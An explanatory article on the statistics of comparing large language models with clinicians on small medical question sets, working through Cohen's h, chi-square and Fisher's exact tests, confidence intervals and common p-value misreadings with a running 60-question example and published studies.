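# Comparing the accuracy of AI and clinicians on small clinical question sets: Cohen's h, chi-square tests and non-significant differences

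## What is compared when an AI system and clinicians answer the same questions?

Researchers often assess medical AI by giving an AI system and clinicians the same clinical questions and comparing how many each answers correctly. The AI system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program such as ChatGPT that produces text in reply to text. Most question sets are small, from a few dozen questions to a few hundred. The result is a pair of percentages, usually with a statistical test of the difference between them. Many papers use the chi-square test, which works on counts of correct and incorrect answers, and some add Cohen's h, a measure of how far apart two proportions are.

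If an AI system scores 85% and clinicians score 75%, those results alone do not show that the AI system is better, or that the two are about equal if the difference was "not significant". A reader will probably draw the first conclusion from the percentages, and may switch to the second on learning that the difference was not significant.

Comparisons of AI systems with clinicians are common. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, covers 187 studies in that one specialty. Of these, 176 measured accuracy and 63 compared the models with ophthalmologists. Only 45 clearly used data from real patients.

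### How the studies work

The simplest design uses an existing examination. Majchrowicz, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, used all 120 multiple-choice questions from Poland's spring 2025 specialist examination in cardiology. The examining body had published the questions and answer key. The researchers entered each question into ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 in a fresh session, in Polish, and recorded the first answer. They compared the models' results with the official results of the 153 physicians who sat the examination. ChatGPT-5 answered 79.2% correctly and the physicians averaged 72.5%. Newer models have since replaced both versions of ChatGPT, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

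When there is an answer key, each question, or item, is marked correct or incorrect, and a side's accuracy is the proportion of items it answers correctly. Judges have to score the answers to open-ended questions. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs and a group of Kenyan clinicians short case descriptions written by nurses. Six family physicians, who did not know which answers came from a machine, scored each response from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including accuracy, omissions and risk of harm. Converting such ratings into a percentage correct requires a passing mark. Mwaniki and colleagues estimated how often each side would score 4 or higher, and a different cut-off would have given different percentages for the same answers.

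It also matters who the clinicians are and how their answers are combined. The Polish figure of 72.5% is an average over 153 people, so it doesn't show how far apart the best and worst candidates were. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) instead divided 90 questions among five physicians. One physician answered each of 30 questions, while two answered each of the other 60 and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers counted the LLMs as correct on a question if at least three of six got it right, so a three–three split counted as correct. The physicians scored 85.6% and the LLMs 94.4%, but the LLM score comes from pooling six models, so a hospital using only one of them could not assume the same accuracy.

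### A running example

Suppose an AI system and one clinician each answer the same 60 questions. The AI system gets 51 right (85%) and the clinician gets 45 right (75%). Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of 10 percentage points.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Clinician | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 120 |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table, after the four counts at its centre. The 120 in the corner is the total number of answers, two for each of the 60 questions. The table doesn't show which questions each got wrong. The clinician may have missed the same nine questions as the AI system and six more, or the two may have missed entirely different questions, and the counts would be the same. The overlap matters for the choice of test because both answered the same questions, so their results come in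 pairs.

### The score and the accuracy behind it

The AI system answered six more of these 60 items correctly than the clinicians did. No statistical test is needed to establish that difference, because it comes directly from counting the correct answers.

The 60 items stand in for a much larger population of questions that an examiner might equally well have set, and people mostly want to know how the AI system and the clinicians would do on that population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" and the score as an estimate of the average over all of it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call performance on the fixed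 set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider one.

Statistical inference is the step from the observed score to the underlying accuracy. It is necessary because the choice of items moves the score even when nothing else changes. Take a clinician who knows the answers to exactly 80% of the questions in a very large bank, and who never guesses or slips. Draw 60 questions at random. On average she will know 48 of them, but a given draw may happen to favour her strong topics or her weak ones. The number she gets right varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of

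√(60 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 3.1 items,

or about 5 percentage points. The binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count in a draw of this kind. A calculation from it for this example puts the chance of a score of 45 or lower, or of 51 or higher, at about 42%. In roughly two draws out of five, then, a clinician whose knowledge never changed would score at least as low as the clinician in the table or at least as high as the AI system.

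Chance also affects the answers. An LLM may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and a tired clinician may misread one. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part due to which questions were drawn and a part due to this inconsistency in answering. Asking the model each question several times and averaging the results reduces the second part, but the first shrinks only with more questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

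This reasoning assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which is true of some studies but not others. Prem and colleagues drew their 90 questions at random from a pool of 300 that six LLMs had written. Their 95% confidence interval for the physicians, 79.4% to 91.7%, therefore describes uncertainty about that pool and gives little information about questions from any other source. Mwaniki and colleagues drew 507 case descriptions from a pool of 5,107, taking up to 46 from each of twelve clinical categories. They included all 18 palliative care cases but only a fraction of the cases in the larger categories, so a plain average over the sample does not estimate the average over the pool. The Polish study used every question in one sitting of the examination, so the only wider population is a hypothetical one, made up of questions the examiners might have asked instead. Assuming such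 a population may be reasonable, but the calculations cannot test that assumption.

### The vocabulary of a test

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the AI system and the clinician have the same underlying accuracy. It does not refer to their scores, because 51 and 45 are different.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no true difference and the test's other assumptions held. In the example, if the two sides were equally accurate and the study were repeated many times with new sets of 60 questions, the p-value would be the share of repeats with a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses the other assumptions because a p-value tests the whole set at once, including the assumption that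 nobody chose the analysis for the result it gave.

Researchers compare the p-value with a *significance threshold*, usually 0.05, which they should set before they see the data. They would call the 10-point gap statistically significant if its p-value were at or below the threshold. Majchrowicz and colleagues set theirs at 0.0167, a third of the usual figure, because they were making several comparisons and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

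*Effect size* means how large the difference is. In the example, the simplest effect size is 10 percentage points. Cohen's h measures the same gap after transforming each proportion to another scale.

A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true difference. The observed difference is 10 points, but 60 questions give only an imprecise estimate, and a wider interval means a less precise one. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions held. The researcher cannot tell whether any single interval contains the true difference.

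A study's *power* is its chance of producing a significant result if there is a true difference of a stated size. For example, if the AI system's underlying accuracy were 10 points higher than the clinicians', power would be the proportion of 60-question sets that produced a significant result. Prem and colleagues calculated in advance that their 90 questions would give about 80% power to detect a gap of 14 to 15 points. They observed a gap of about nine points.

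### Two ways to misread a p-value

Prem and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.08 for the difference between physicians and LLMs. This value is calculated on the assumption that the two are equally accurate, so it does not mean there is an 8% probability that they are. Calculating that probability would require an estimate of how plausible equal accuracy was before the study began, which an ordinary significance test does not use. In the American Statistical Association's 2016 *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar write that a p-value is a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, and "is not a statement about the explanation itself".

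The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, so it is also a mistake to read it as a measure of how big the difference is. In the Polish results, ChatGPT-5 led the physicians by 6.7 percentage points over all 120 questions, with a p-value of 0.100. On the 58 questions that described a clinical case, it led by 6.9 points, but the p-value was 0.248, mainly because there were about half as many questions.

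Training offers only limited protection against either mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals understand these terms, with more than 15,000 participants in total. In a survey of 247 Australian general practitioners, 29% correctly interpreted a p-value of 0.05. In another survey, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions, on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. One experiment asked psychology students to guess the size of an effect from the word "significant" or "non-significant" alone, and they tended to guess a large effect for "significant" and a negligible one for "non-significant". The exact percentages deserve some caution,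 because the questionnaires vary a lot in quality and Lytsy and colleagues found some whose official answer was wrong. Similar misunderstandings recur across five decades and many professions.

### Better, not detectably different, or equally good

Someone writing up the example could conclude that the AI system is better than the clinician, that the study detected no difference, or that the two are equally good. Published reports often switch between these conclusions.

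"The AI system is better" is a claim about underlying accuracy. The raw scores, 51 against 45, do not establish it, because luck in the choice of questions could produce that gap. The claim needs evidence that a difference of zero fits the data poorly. "No difference was detected" is a claim about the study, and means only that the p-value was above the threshold. Asking few enough questions can guarantee this result, whatever the underlying difference. "Equally good" is again a claim about underlying accuracy, and requires evidence against every difference large enough to matter. Researchers have to set a margin, the smallest difference that matters, before collecting that evidence.

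*AI in the Hot Seat*, a 2026 comparison of LLMs with physicians on emergency cardiology cases, found that two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, did not differ significantly from the physicians, and then reported that these models "showed similar performance, indicating potential clinical usefulness". But the 95% interval for DeepSeek ran from about 9 points below the physicians to 5 points above. Calling the performance similar ignores the clinical question of whether a deficit of 9 points would be tolerable in an emergency.

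Prem and colleagues reported that the difference was not significant and stated that their design could not establish equivalence. Majchrowicz and colleagues were also careful, concluding only that they had detected no significant difference. Their interval for ChatGPT-5's lead over the physicians ran from −0.6 to 14.0 points. That range includes zero, but only just, and most of its values would put the model well ahead. Interpreting "no significant difference" as a tie would therefore mean choosing one of the values in the range that fit the data least well.

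## What does Cohen's h measure?

Cohen's h measures how far apart two proportions are on a scale that stretches towards 0% and 100%. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore gives a larger h near the top of the range than in the middle. The measure is named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wanted it for planning studies. Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, defines it as

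h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The arcsine of a number is the angle whose sine is that number, measured here in radians (π radians make 180 degrees). For the running example, the steps are:

| Step | AI system | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Square root | 0.922 | 0.866 |
| Arcsine of the square root | 1.173 | 1.047 |
| Doubled | 2.346 | 2.094 |

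Subtracting 2.094 from 2.346 gives an h of about 0.25. It is positive because the AI system, which comes first in the subtraction, has the higher score. Cohen also allows an unsigned version, but a paper comparing AI with clinicians should keep the sign and state which side it subtracted. h is not a percentage, and its largest possible value is π, or about 3.14, for 100% against 0%.

### Why the arcsine?

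Cohen's h addresses the fact that the noise in a score depends on the underlying accuracy. If the AI or clinician group has an underlying accuracy of p and answers n items, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the score and p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 items, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points when p is 50%, 4.6 points when it is 85% and 2.8 points when it is 95%. A 10-point gap is therefore easier to detect near the top or bottom of the range than in the middle, because there is less noise.

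Cohen illustrates this with two pairs of proportions, each 20 points apart. With 46 people in each group and the usual 0.05 significance threshold, a study has a 48% chance of detecting a true difference between 65% and 45%, but an 82% chance of detecting one between 25% and 5%. Someone planning a study therefore can't determine the required sample size from the 20-point difference alone.

The arcsine removes the dependence on p. When p changes by a small amount, 2 arcsin(√p) changes by 1/√(p(1 − p)) times that amount. The standard error is stretched by the same factor:

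√(p(1 − p)/n) × 1/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/√n.

The p(1 − p) terms cancel, so the transformed score has a variance of about 1/n at any accuracy. With 60 items, the transformed score's standard error is about 0.13 whether accuracy is 50%, 85% or 95%.

The arcsine transformation is older than Cohen's book. Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023), in *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, trace it to work by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which Zubin applied to proportions and Anscombe later refined. Those versions don't double the arcsine. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, give the variance of the undoubled form as 1/(4n), and Cohen's doubling makes it 1/n.

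The result is an approximation, and it is less reliable with few items or with accuracies close to 0% or 100%. Laurencelle and Cousineau ran simulations to see how much data a test based on the arcsine needs before its false-alarm rate settles near 5%. When the more extreme of two groups scores 85%, their rule of thumb gives a minimum of 60 observations in total, and the running example has 120.

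Because sampling noise in the transformed proportions is about the same at every level of accuracy, a given h is about equally easy to detect at any level. Cohen could therefore use a single set of sample-size tables to cover all pairs of proportions. This is a good reason to use h when planning a study, but a weaker reason to use it when describing results, because the formula doesn't account for how much a wrong answer matters.

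When the two accuracies are fairly close, h is roughly the difference between them measured in standard deviations of a single answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. That standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average accuracy. In the example, p is 0.80, so the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and dividing the difference in proportions, 0.10, by 0.4 gives 0.25 again.

Equal gaps in accuracy can give different values of h. An increase from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, but an increase from 85% to 95% gives 0.34. Scores on individual questions vary less at higher accuracies, so the same 10 points are a larger fraction of a standard deviation. For an increase from 90% to 100%, the exact formula gives 0.64.

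### Small, medium and large

Cohen proposed calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table starts with the lower of two accuracies and shows how high the other must be to give each h. The first three rows are Cohen's own pairs, and the last row is calculated from the same formula.

| Lower accuracy | "Small" (h = 0.2) | "Medium" (h = 0.5) | "Large" (h = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 65% | 78% |
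| 60% | 70% | 82% | 92% |
| 80% | 87% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.5% | Impossible |

By these labels the running example, at 0.25, is a little above small.

Cohen says in *A Power Primer* (1992) that he set the values for small, medium and large effects subjectively. He meant a medium effect to be one "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small was below it. His 1988 book says the values had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition", and advises readers to avoid the conventions if they can and rely on theory or experience in their own field instead. Cohen offered the conventions because researchers planning a study have to assume some effect size, and many had no idea what to assume.

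The impossible cell in the table matters especially for medical question sets, where scores are often high. If clinicians score above about 85%, an AI system cannot achieve a "large" lead over them even with a perfect score. Above about 94%, it cannot achieve a "medium" one. If clinicians score 99%, a perfect AI score gives an h of 0.20. A reader who sees only the label "small" may conclude that the AI system offers little improvement, without realising that little improvement was possible.

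Papers also sometimes judge one effect-size measure by another's thresholds. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, a 2025 comparison of language models and medical students on orthopaedic questions, reports values of Cohen's g above 9 and calls them very large because they exceed 0.8. These values are impossible, because g is the distance of a proportion from 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.5. Cohen's convention for a large g is 0.25, and the 0.8 threshold is for other indexes, including h.

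### Does a small h mean a small clinical difference?

If one side answers 99% of questions correctly and the other 97%, Cohen's h is about 0.15, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Yet over 1,000 questions, the first side would make 10 errors and the second 30. If each question asked whether two drugs were safe to take together, and the answers guided real prescriptions, few hospitals would dismiss the difference because h was small.

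For 60% against 50%, h is 0.20, which is larger than in the first case. The side scoring 50% makes only 1.25 times as many errors, but that is 100 more per 1,000 questions, compared with 20 more in the first case. Which gap is worse depends on how much harm an error does and how often the decision comes up. The 20 extra errors per 1,000 could be the more serious problem if they are dangerous and the decision is common.

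Cohen was aware of this. In his book, he discusses a treatment that raises survival from 45% to 55%, which is an h of 0.20 and so "small" in his own scheme, and remarks that most people would consider the difference important. *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, a teaching handout from East Carolina University, describes a trial of daily aspirin against a placebo. The correlation between taking aspirin and having a heart attack had a magnitude of only 0.034, which corresponds to an h of about 0.07 if the two groups are equal in size. The trial is included as a warning that an effect that looks trivial in one context may be large in another.

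The labels can also make a difference seem more important than it is. An AI system might outscore clinicians by an h of 0.5 on a question set full of rare syndromes and the names of obscure signs. That gap would be real and easy to detect, but it might not change how anyone treats a patient.

### Other ways to express the gap

The difference between two accuracies can be measured in several ways. According to *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure*, a paper on combining clinical trials, the standard measures all come from transforming both proportions. Subtracting the untransformed proportions gives the difference in percentage points. Subtracting their arcsine transforms and doubling the result gives Cohen's h, and subtracting the logarithms of their odds gives the logarithm of the odds ratio.

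The odds of a correct answer are the number correct divided by the number incorrect. In the example they are 51/9 = 5.67 for the AI system and 45/15 = 3 for the clinician, so the odds ratio is 1.89. The risk ratio for errors is 15/9 = 1.67, so the clinician made 1.67 times as many errors as the AI system. The table gives all four measures for the example and the other pairs used above.

| Accuracies | Point difference | Cohen's h | Ratio of errors | Odds ratio |
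|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 85% and 75% | 10 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| 95% and 85% | 10 | 0.34 | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 99% and 97% | 2 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

For most readers, the percentage-point difference is the best place to start, provided the paper also gives both accuracies. It is the number of extra correct answers per 100 questions, and a clinician can judge whether that number matters.

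The ratio of errors is more informative when both sides score highly and errors are serious. By this measure, 99% and 97% are further apart than 60% and 50%, because the ratio is 3 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. The ratio can look alarming when errors are very rare, and it is unstable in small sets. On 100 questions, 99% against 97% is one error against three, and one more mistake by the better side would cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5. Both error counts should appear beside the ratio.

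The odds ratio is mainly useful in statistical models, for example to adjust for each question's difficulty or specialty. It has no upper limit as one side's accuracy approaches 100%. But people easily misread an odds ratio of 1.89 as "89% more accurate", when the AI system's accuracy in the example is only about 13% higher in relative terms (85 divided by 75). Lin and Xu still consider odds easier to interpret than the arcsine, which they say is mainly a technical device.

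Cohen's h is therefore useful for planning studies, and for comparing gaps across question sets of very different difficulty when the aim is to judge how easily a study could detect each gap. It is harder to explain to a clinician than the other measures because it uses an arcsine scale, which people don't use to make decisions.

The choice of measure can change how impressive a result sounds, even when every figure is correct. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek*, a 2026 study, tested the two models on 100 questions from a Chinese examination for senior ultrasound specialists. ChatGPT-5 answered 74 correctly and DeepSeek 60. The paper reports this as a difference of 14 points and a 23% relative improvement in correct answers. From the same counts, we can calculate that ChatGPT-5 made 35% fewer errors, that its odds of a correct answer were 90% higher, and that h was 0.30.

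### An interval for h

Like a percentage score, h is an estimate, but its formula doesn't include the number of questions. Champely, in *Effect size calculation for proportions*, documents a function in the statistical language R that takes two proportions and returns h. For scores of 85% and 75%, it returns 0.25 whether each side answered 60 questions or 60,000.

The standard error follows from the variance of 1/n. Variances add when the two scores are independent, so, as *Cohen's h for Independent Proportions*, the documentation for another R function, sets out, the standard error of h is about

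√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items that each side answered. The 95% interval is h plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the example:

- the standard error is √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.183;
- 1.96 × 0.183 = 0.358;
- the interval runs from 0.252 − 0.358 to 0.252 + 0.358, or about −0.11 to 0.61.

The lower end of the range (h = −0.11) is a trivial lead for the clinician, and the upper end (h = 0.61) is more than a "medium" lead for the AI system. If the clinician's underlying accuracy were 75%, the AI system's would be about 70% at the lower end and about 95% at the upper end. The label "a small effect" describes only the middle of this range.

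With 60 questions for each side, the interval extends 0.36 either side of h, whatever the scores, so it includes zero whenever the observed h is smaller than 0.36. Dividing h by its standard error gives a significance test that usually agrees closely with the chi-square test. For the ultrasound examination, with 100 questions each, h was 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58. The difference was significant, but the interval includes effects from less than small to more than medium.

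These intervals depend on two assumptions. The first is that the two sides' results are independent, but in both examples they answered the same questions. If both sides tend to find the same questions hard, some of the chance variation from the choice of questions affects both scores alike and cancels out in the comparison, so the true uncertainty is smaller than the formula gives.

The second assumption is that a side's answers are independent, which may fail if several questions refer to the same case description. According to *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables*, a correlation of ρ between answers multiplies the variance of the transformed score by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.02 between every pair of a side's 60 answers would more than double the variance. If that held for both sides, the interval in the running example would extend 0.53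 either way instead of 0.36.

### Cohen's h on larger medical question sets

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) shows how h can be useful when sampling noise is much smaller. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested five fairly small models from the Gemma and MedGemma families on three sets of medical questions, with 655, 1,000 and 7,663 items, to see whether medical training, longer reasoning or access to relevant text could make up for the cheaper models' size. Stronger models are available, so these scores don't show how accurate the best AI can be.

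They report h beside the point difference for their main comparisons, on the grounds that p-values alone do not convey practical importance when the starting accuracies differ. Three of their results on the largest set were:

| Change | Accuracy | Point difference | Cohen's h (unsigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest medical model made to reason at greater length | 58.1% to 80.1% | +22.0 | 0.48 |
| Smallest model asked to reason step by step instead of answering directly | 34.6% to 27.7% | −6.9 | 0.15 |
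| Largest medical model made to reason at length, compared with a majority vote over five of its answers | 76.9% to 80.1% | +3.2 | 0.08 |

The last row is the most useful for understanding h because its p-value was below 0.002, but its h of 0.08 is well below 0.2, the threshold for a "small" effect. With 7,663 questions, a study can detect differences that few users would notice, and reporting an effect size beside the p-value shows how small those differences are. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula give confidence intervals for the accuracies but not for h. The formula for independent scores gives an interval for h of about 0.05 to 0.11, which is entirely below 0.2.

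The point difference of 3.2 gives much the same information, though. In all three rows, h is between 2.2 and 2.4 times the gap expressed as a proportion, because none of the accuracies is close to 0% or 100%. h and the point difference would diverge more if the models scored 95% or higher.

All of their h values compare one model set-up with another. For the comparison with physicians, they give only percentages. That comparison uses the 655-item set, which comes from Israeli specialist examinations that 849 physicians also sat. The median physician scored between 70% and 80%, depending on the specialty. The best model set-up scored 60.3% and failed the examination, which had a pass mark of 65%. That shortfall works out to an h of 0.10, half of what Cohen would call small.

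## What does a chi-square test do with the counts?

Pearson's chi-square test measures how far the counts in a table are from those expected if the AI system and the clinician were equally accurate. Its result, unlike Cohen's h, depends on the number of questions. The test is meant for two separate sets of questions, so we assume for now that the AI system and the clinician in the running example each answered a different set of 60, drawn at random from the same bank.

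### The calculation

Together, the AI and the clinicians gave 96 correct answers out of 120, or 80%. If their underlying accuracy is the same, 80% is the best estimate of it, and each side should get about 48 questions right and 12 wrong. These are the expected counts. For each of the four cells, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count.

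| | Observed | Expected | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, correct | 51 | 48 | +3 | 9/48 = 0.1875 |
| AI system, incorrect | 9 | 12 | −3 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Clinician, correct | 45 | 48 | −3 | 9/48 = 0.1875 |
| Clinician, incorrect | 15 | 12 | +3 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The contributions add up to 1.875, which is the chi-square statistic. Squaring prevents the positive and negative differences from cancelling. Dividing by the expected count gives a difference of three more weight when that count is 12 than when it is 48, so most of the statistic comes from the incorrect answers.

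Converting the statistic to a p-value also requires the degrees of freedom, which is the number of cells that can vary once the totals are fixed. With the totals in the example, knowing that the AI system got 51 right is enough to fill in the other three cells, so there is one degree of freedom and the p-value is about 0.17. With one degree of freedom, the p-value falls to 0.05 when the statistic reaches 3.84.

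Statisticians once disagreed about the degrees of freedom. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, recounts that Karl Pearson introduced the test in 1900 but thought a two-by-two table had three degrees of freedom. Ronald Fisher pointed out the error in 1922. Udny Yule had meanwhile generated 350 such tables with mechanical devices to see how the statistic behaved, and his results agreed with Fisher. With three degrees of freedom, the p-value in the running example would be 0.60.

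### The two-proportion z-test

Some papers report a z statistic instead. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference between the two accuracies by its standard error, calculated as if both sides had the pooled accuracy of 80%:

z = (0.85 − 0.75) / √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.10 / 0.073 = 1.369.

Squaring the z statistic, 1.369, gives the chi-square statistic, 1.875. The same relation holds for any two-by-two table, so the two tests always give the same two-sided p-value and there is no need to report both. Only the sign of z adds information, by showing who scored higher.

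In the Polish cardiology study, ChatGPT-4 answered 69.0% of the 58 clinical questions correctly and ChatGPT-5 answered 77.6%. Majchrowicz and colleagues report a z of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.294 for the difference. Squaring z gives a chi-square of 1.10, with the same p-value.

The comparison with physicians used a different test, the one-sample z-test, which treats the physicians' average of 72.5% as a fixed number and allows for chance only in the model's score. This test gave a p-value of 0.100 for ChatGPT-5's lead. Entering the physicians' average as 87 correct answers out of 120 in the two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.23. Neither test is quite right, because the z-test doesn't account for how the physicians' average would also change with a different set of questions, and the two-proportion test treats an average over 153 people as if one person had produced it.

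### When the counts are small

A chi-square test uses a smooth curve, the chi-square distribution, to convert its statistic to a p-value. But counts are whole numbers, so the statistic can take only certain values, and very few when there are few questions. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of 10. The statistic had at most 31 possible values, and the p-values clustered at a few points, although they should spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no true difference.

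The usual rule is to avoid the ordinary chi-square test on a two-by-two table if any expected count is below 5. For larger tables, the rule in *Statistics decrypted*, a guide for medical researchers, is to avoid it if more than 20% of the cells have an expected count below 5. Yates traces the figure of 5 to a rule of thumb in Fisher's 1925 textbook and considers it more doubtful for tests with one degree of freedom than for larger tables.

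The rule applies to expected counts, so a table can satisfy it even if one side made only two or three errors. In the running example, the smallest expected count is 12, well above 5. High scores can break the rule even in a moderately sized set. When each side answers 60 questions, the expected number of errors per side falls below 5 once their average accuracy exceeds about 92%.

Yates's correction, published in 1934, is one of two common remedies. It subtracts 0.5 from the size of each difference between observed and expected counts before squaring it. In the example, each difference falls from 3 to 2.5 and the statistic falls from 1.875 to 1.30, so the p-value rises from 0.17 to 0.25. The statistical language R applies this correction to two-by-two tables by default, so two people can run "a chi-square test" on the same counts and get different results.

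The other remedy, Fisher's exact test, does without the smooth curve. Imagine writing the 120 answers on cards, 24 of them marked incorrect, then shuffling the cards and dealing 60 to each side. If the two sides are equally accurate, the observed split of errors is just one result of such a deal. The probability that exactly 9 of the 24 incorrect cards go to the AI system is

C(60, 9) × C(60, 15) / C(120, 24) ≈ 0.072,

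where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cards from a. Adding the probabilities of 8 errors, 7 and so on down to zero gives 0.127. Doubling this to include equally large leads for the clinician gives a p-value of 0.25. Yates's correction gave almost the same answer, as it should, because he designed it to approximate the exact test.

### Are the corrected and exact tests too conservative?

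A test is conservative if it produces false alarms less often than its stated rate. Fisher's test at a threshold of 0.05 is conservative, sometimes very, so it also misses more true differences. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a fault.

Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, show how much the tests' p-values can differ. In their example, one group has 1 success out of 10 and the other has 5 out of 10. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.051, Yates's version of it gives 0.143, and Fisher's test gives 0.141.

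Critics of the conservative tests argue that they give up power for no good reason. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, compared five tests and found Yates's correction always inferior to Fisher's test. They considered Fisher's test itself so conservative that researchers should look for alternatives. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, favour unconditional tests, which allow the total number of correct answers to vary, as it would if someone repeated the study. These tests keep the false-alarm rate within its limit and usually have more power than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples.

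Yates defended Fisher's exact test. He argued that the total number of correct answers reveals almost nothing about which side is more accurate but does show how informative the table is, so a table should be compared with others that have the same total. Suppose the two sides in the example had made only five errors between them. Even if one side had made all five, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.057, so no split of the errors could reach significance. On Yates's view, the analysis should take that into account. Pearson's test would give 0.022 for the same counts.

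Yates also thought that the charge of conservatism came from insisting on a fixed threshold. The chance of at least 8 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin is 0.055, and the chance of at least 9 is 0.011. A test for too many heads with a threshold of 0.05 therefore requires at least 9, which gives a false alarm rate of only 1.1%. The probabilities are correct, but no possible result gives exactly 5%. Yates advised reporting the actual p-value and not worrying about the threshold. Upton (1992), in *Fisher's Exact Test*, took a similar view after earlier arguing the opposite, and *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, describes using Fisher's test on unpaired data as "never wrong".

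Choi and colleagues agree with Yates that fixing the total loses very little information about the difference. But in their example it also cuts the number of possible tables from 121 to 7, so the p-value can change only in large steps. One compromise is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed table. It is 0.076 in their example and about 0.18 in the running example, where Pearson's test gives a similar 0.17.

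The dispute hardly matters for the running example, since 0.17 and 0.25 are both well above 0.05, but it can matter in real studies. In the comparison by Prem and colleagues, the LLMs got 85 of 90 questions right and the physicians 77. If these had been separate sets of questions, Pearson's test would give a p-value of 0.047 and Yates's correction would raise it to 0.08. The smallest expected count is 9, so the usual rule would allow either test. Researchers should therefore choose the test before seeing the data and name it in the paper. A conservative test is cautious only when researchers are claiming a difference, because it also makes it easier to report that AI and clinicians did not differ significantly.

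### How the number of questions changes the p-value

Suppose the two accuracies stay at 85% and 75% but the number of questions grows.

| Questions per side | Correct (AI system, clinician) | Cohen's h | Chi-square | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51, 45 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 0.17 |
| 120 | 102, 90 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.053 |
| 240 | 204, 180 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.006 |

Doubling the number of questions doubles the statistic, and the p-value falls from unremarkable to very small.

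There is a simple link between the two measures. With n questions per side, dividing h by its standard error, √(2/n), and squaring the result gives

chi-square ≈ n × h² / 2.

For 60 questions this comes to 60 × 0.252² / 2 = 1.90, close to the 1.875 from the counts. The p-value therefore depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so a reader cannot work out the difference from the p-value alone. Scores of 81% and 79% on 1,500 questions per side also give a chi-square of 1.875 and a p-value of 0.17, but h is only 0.05.

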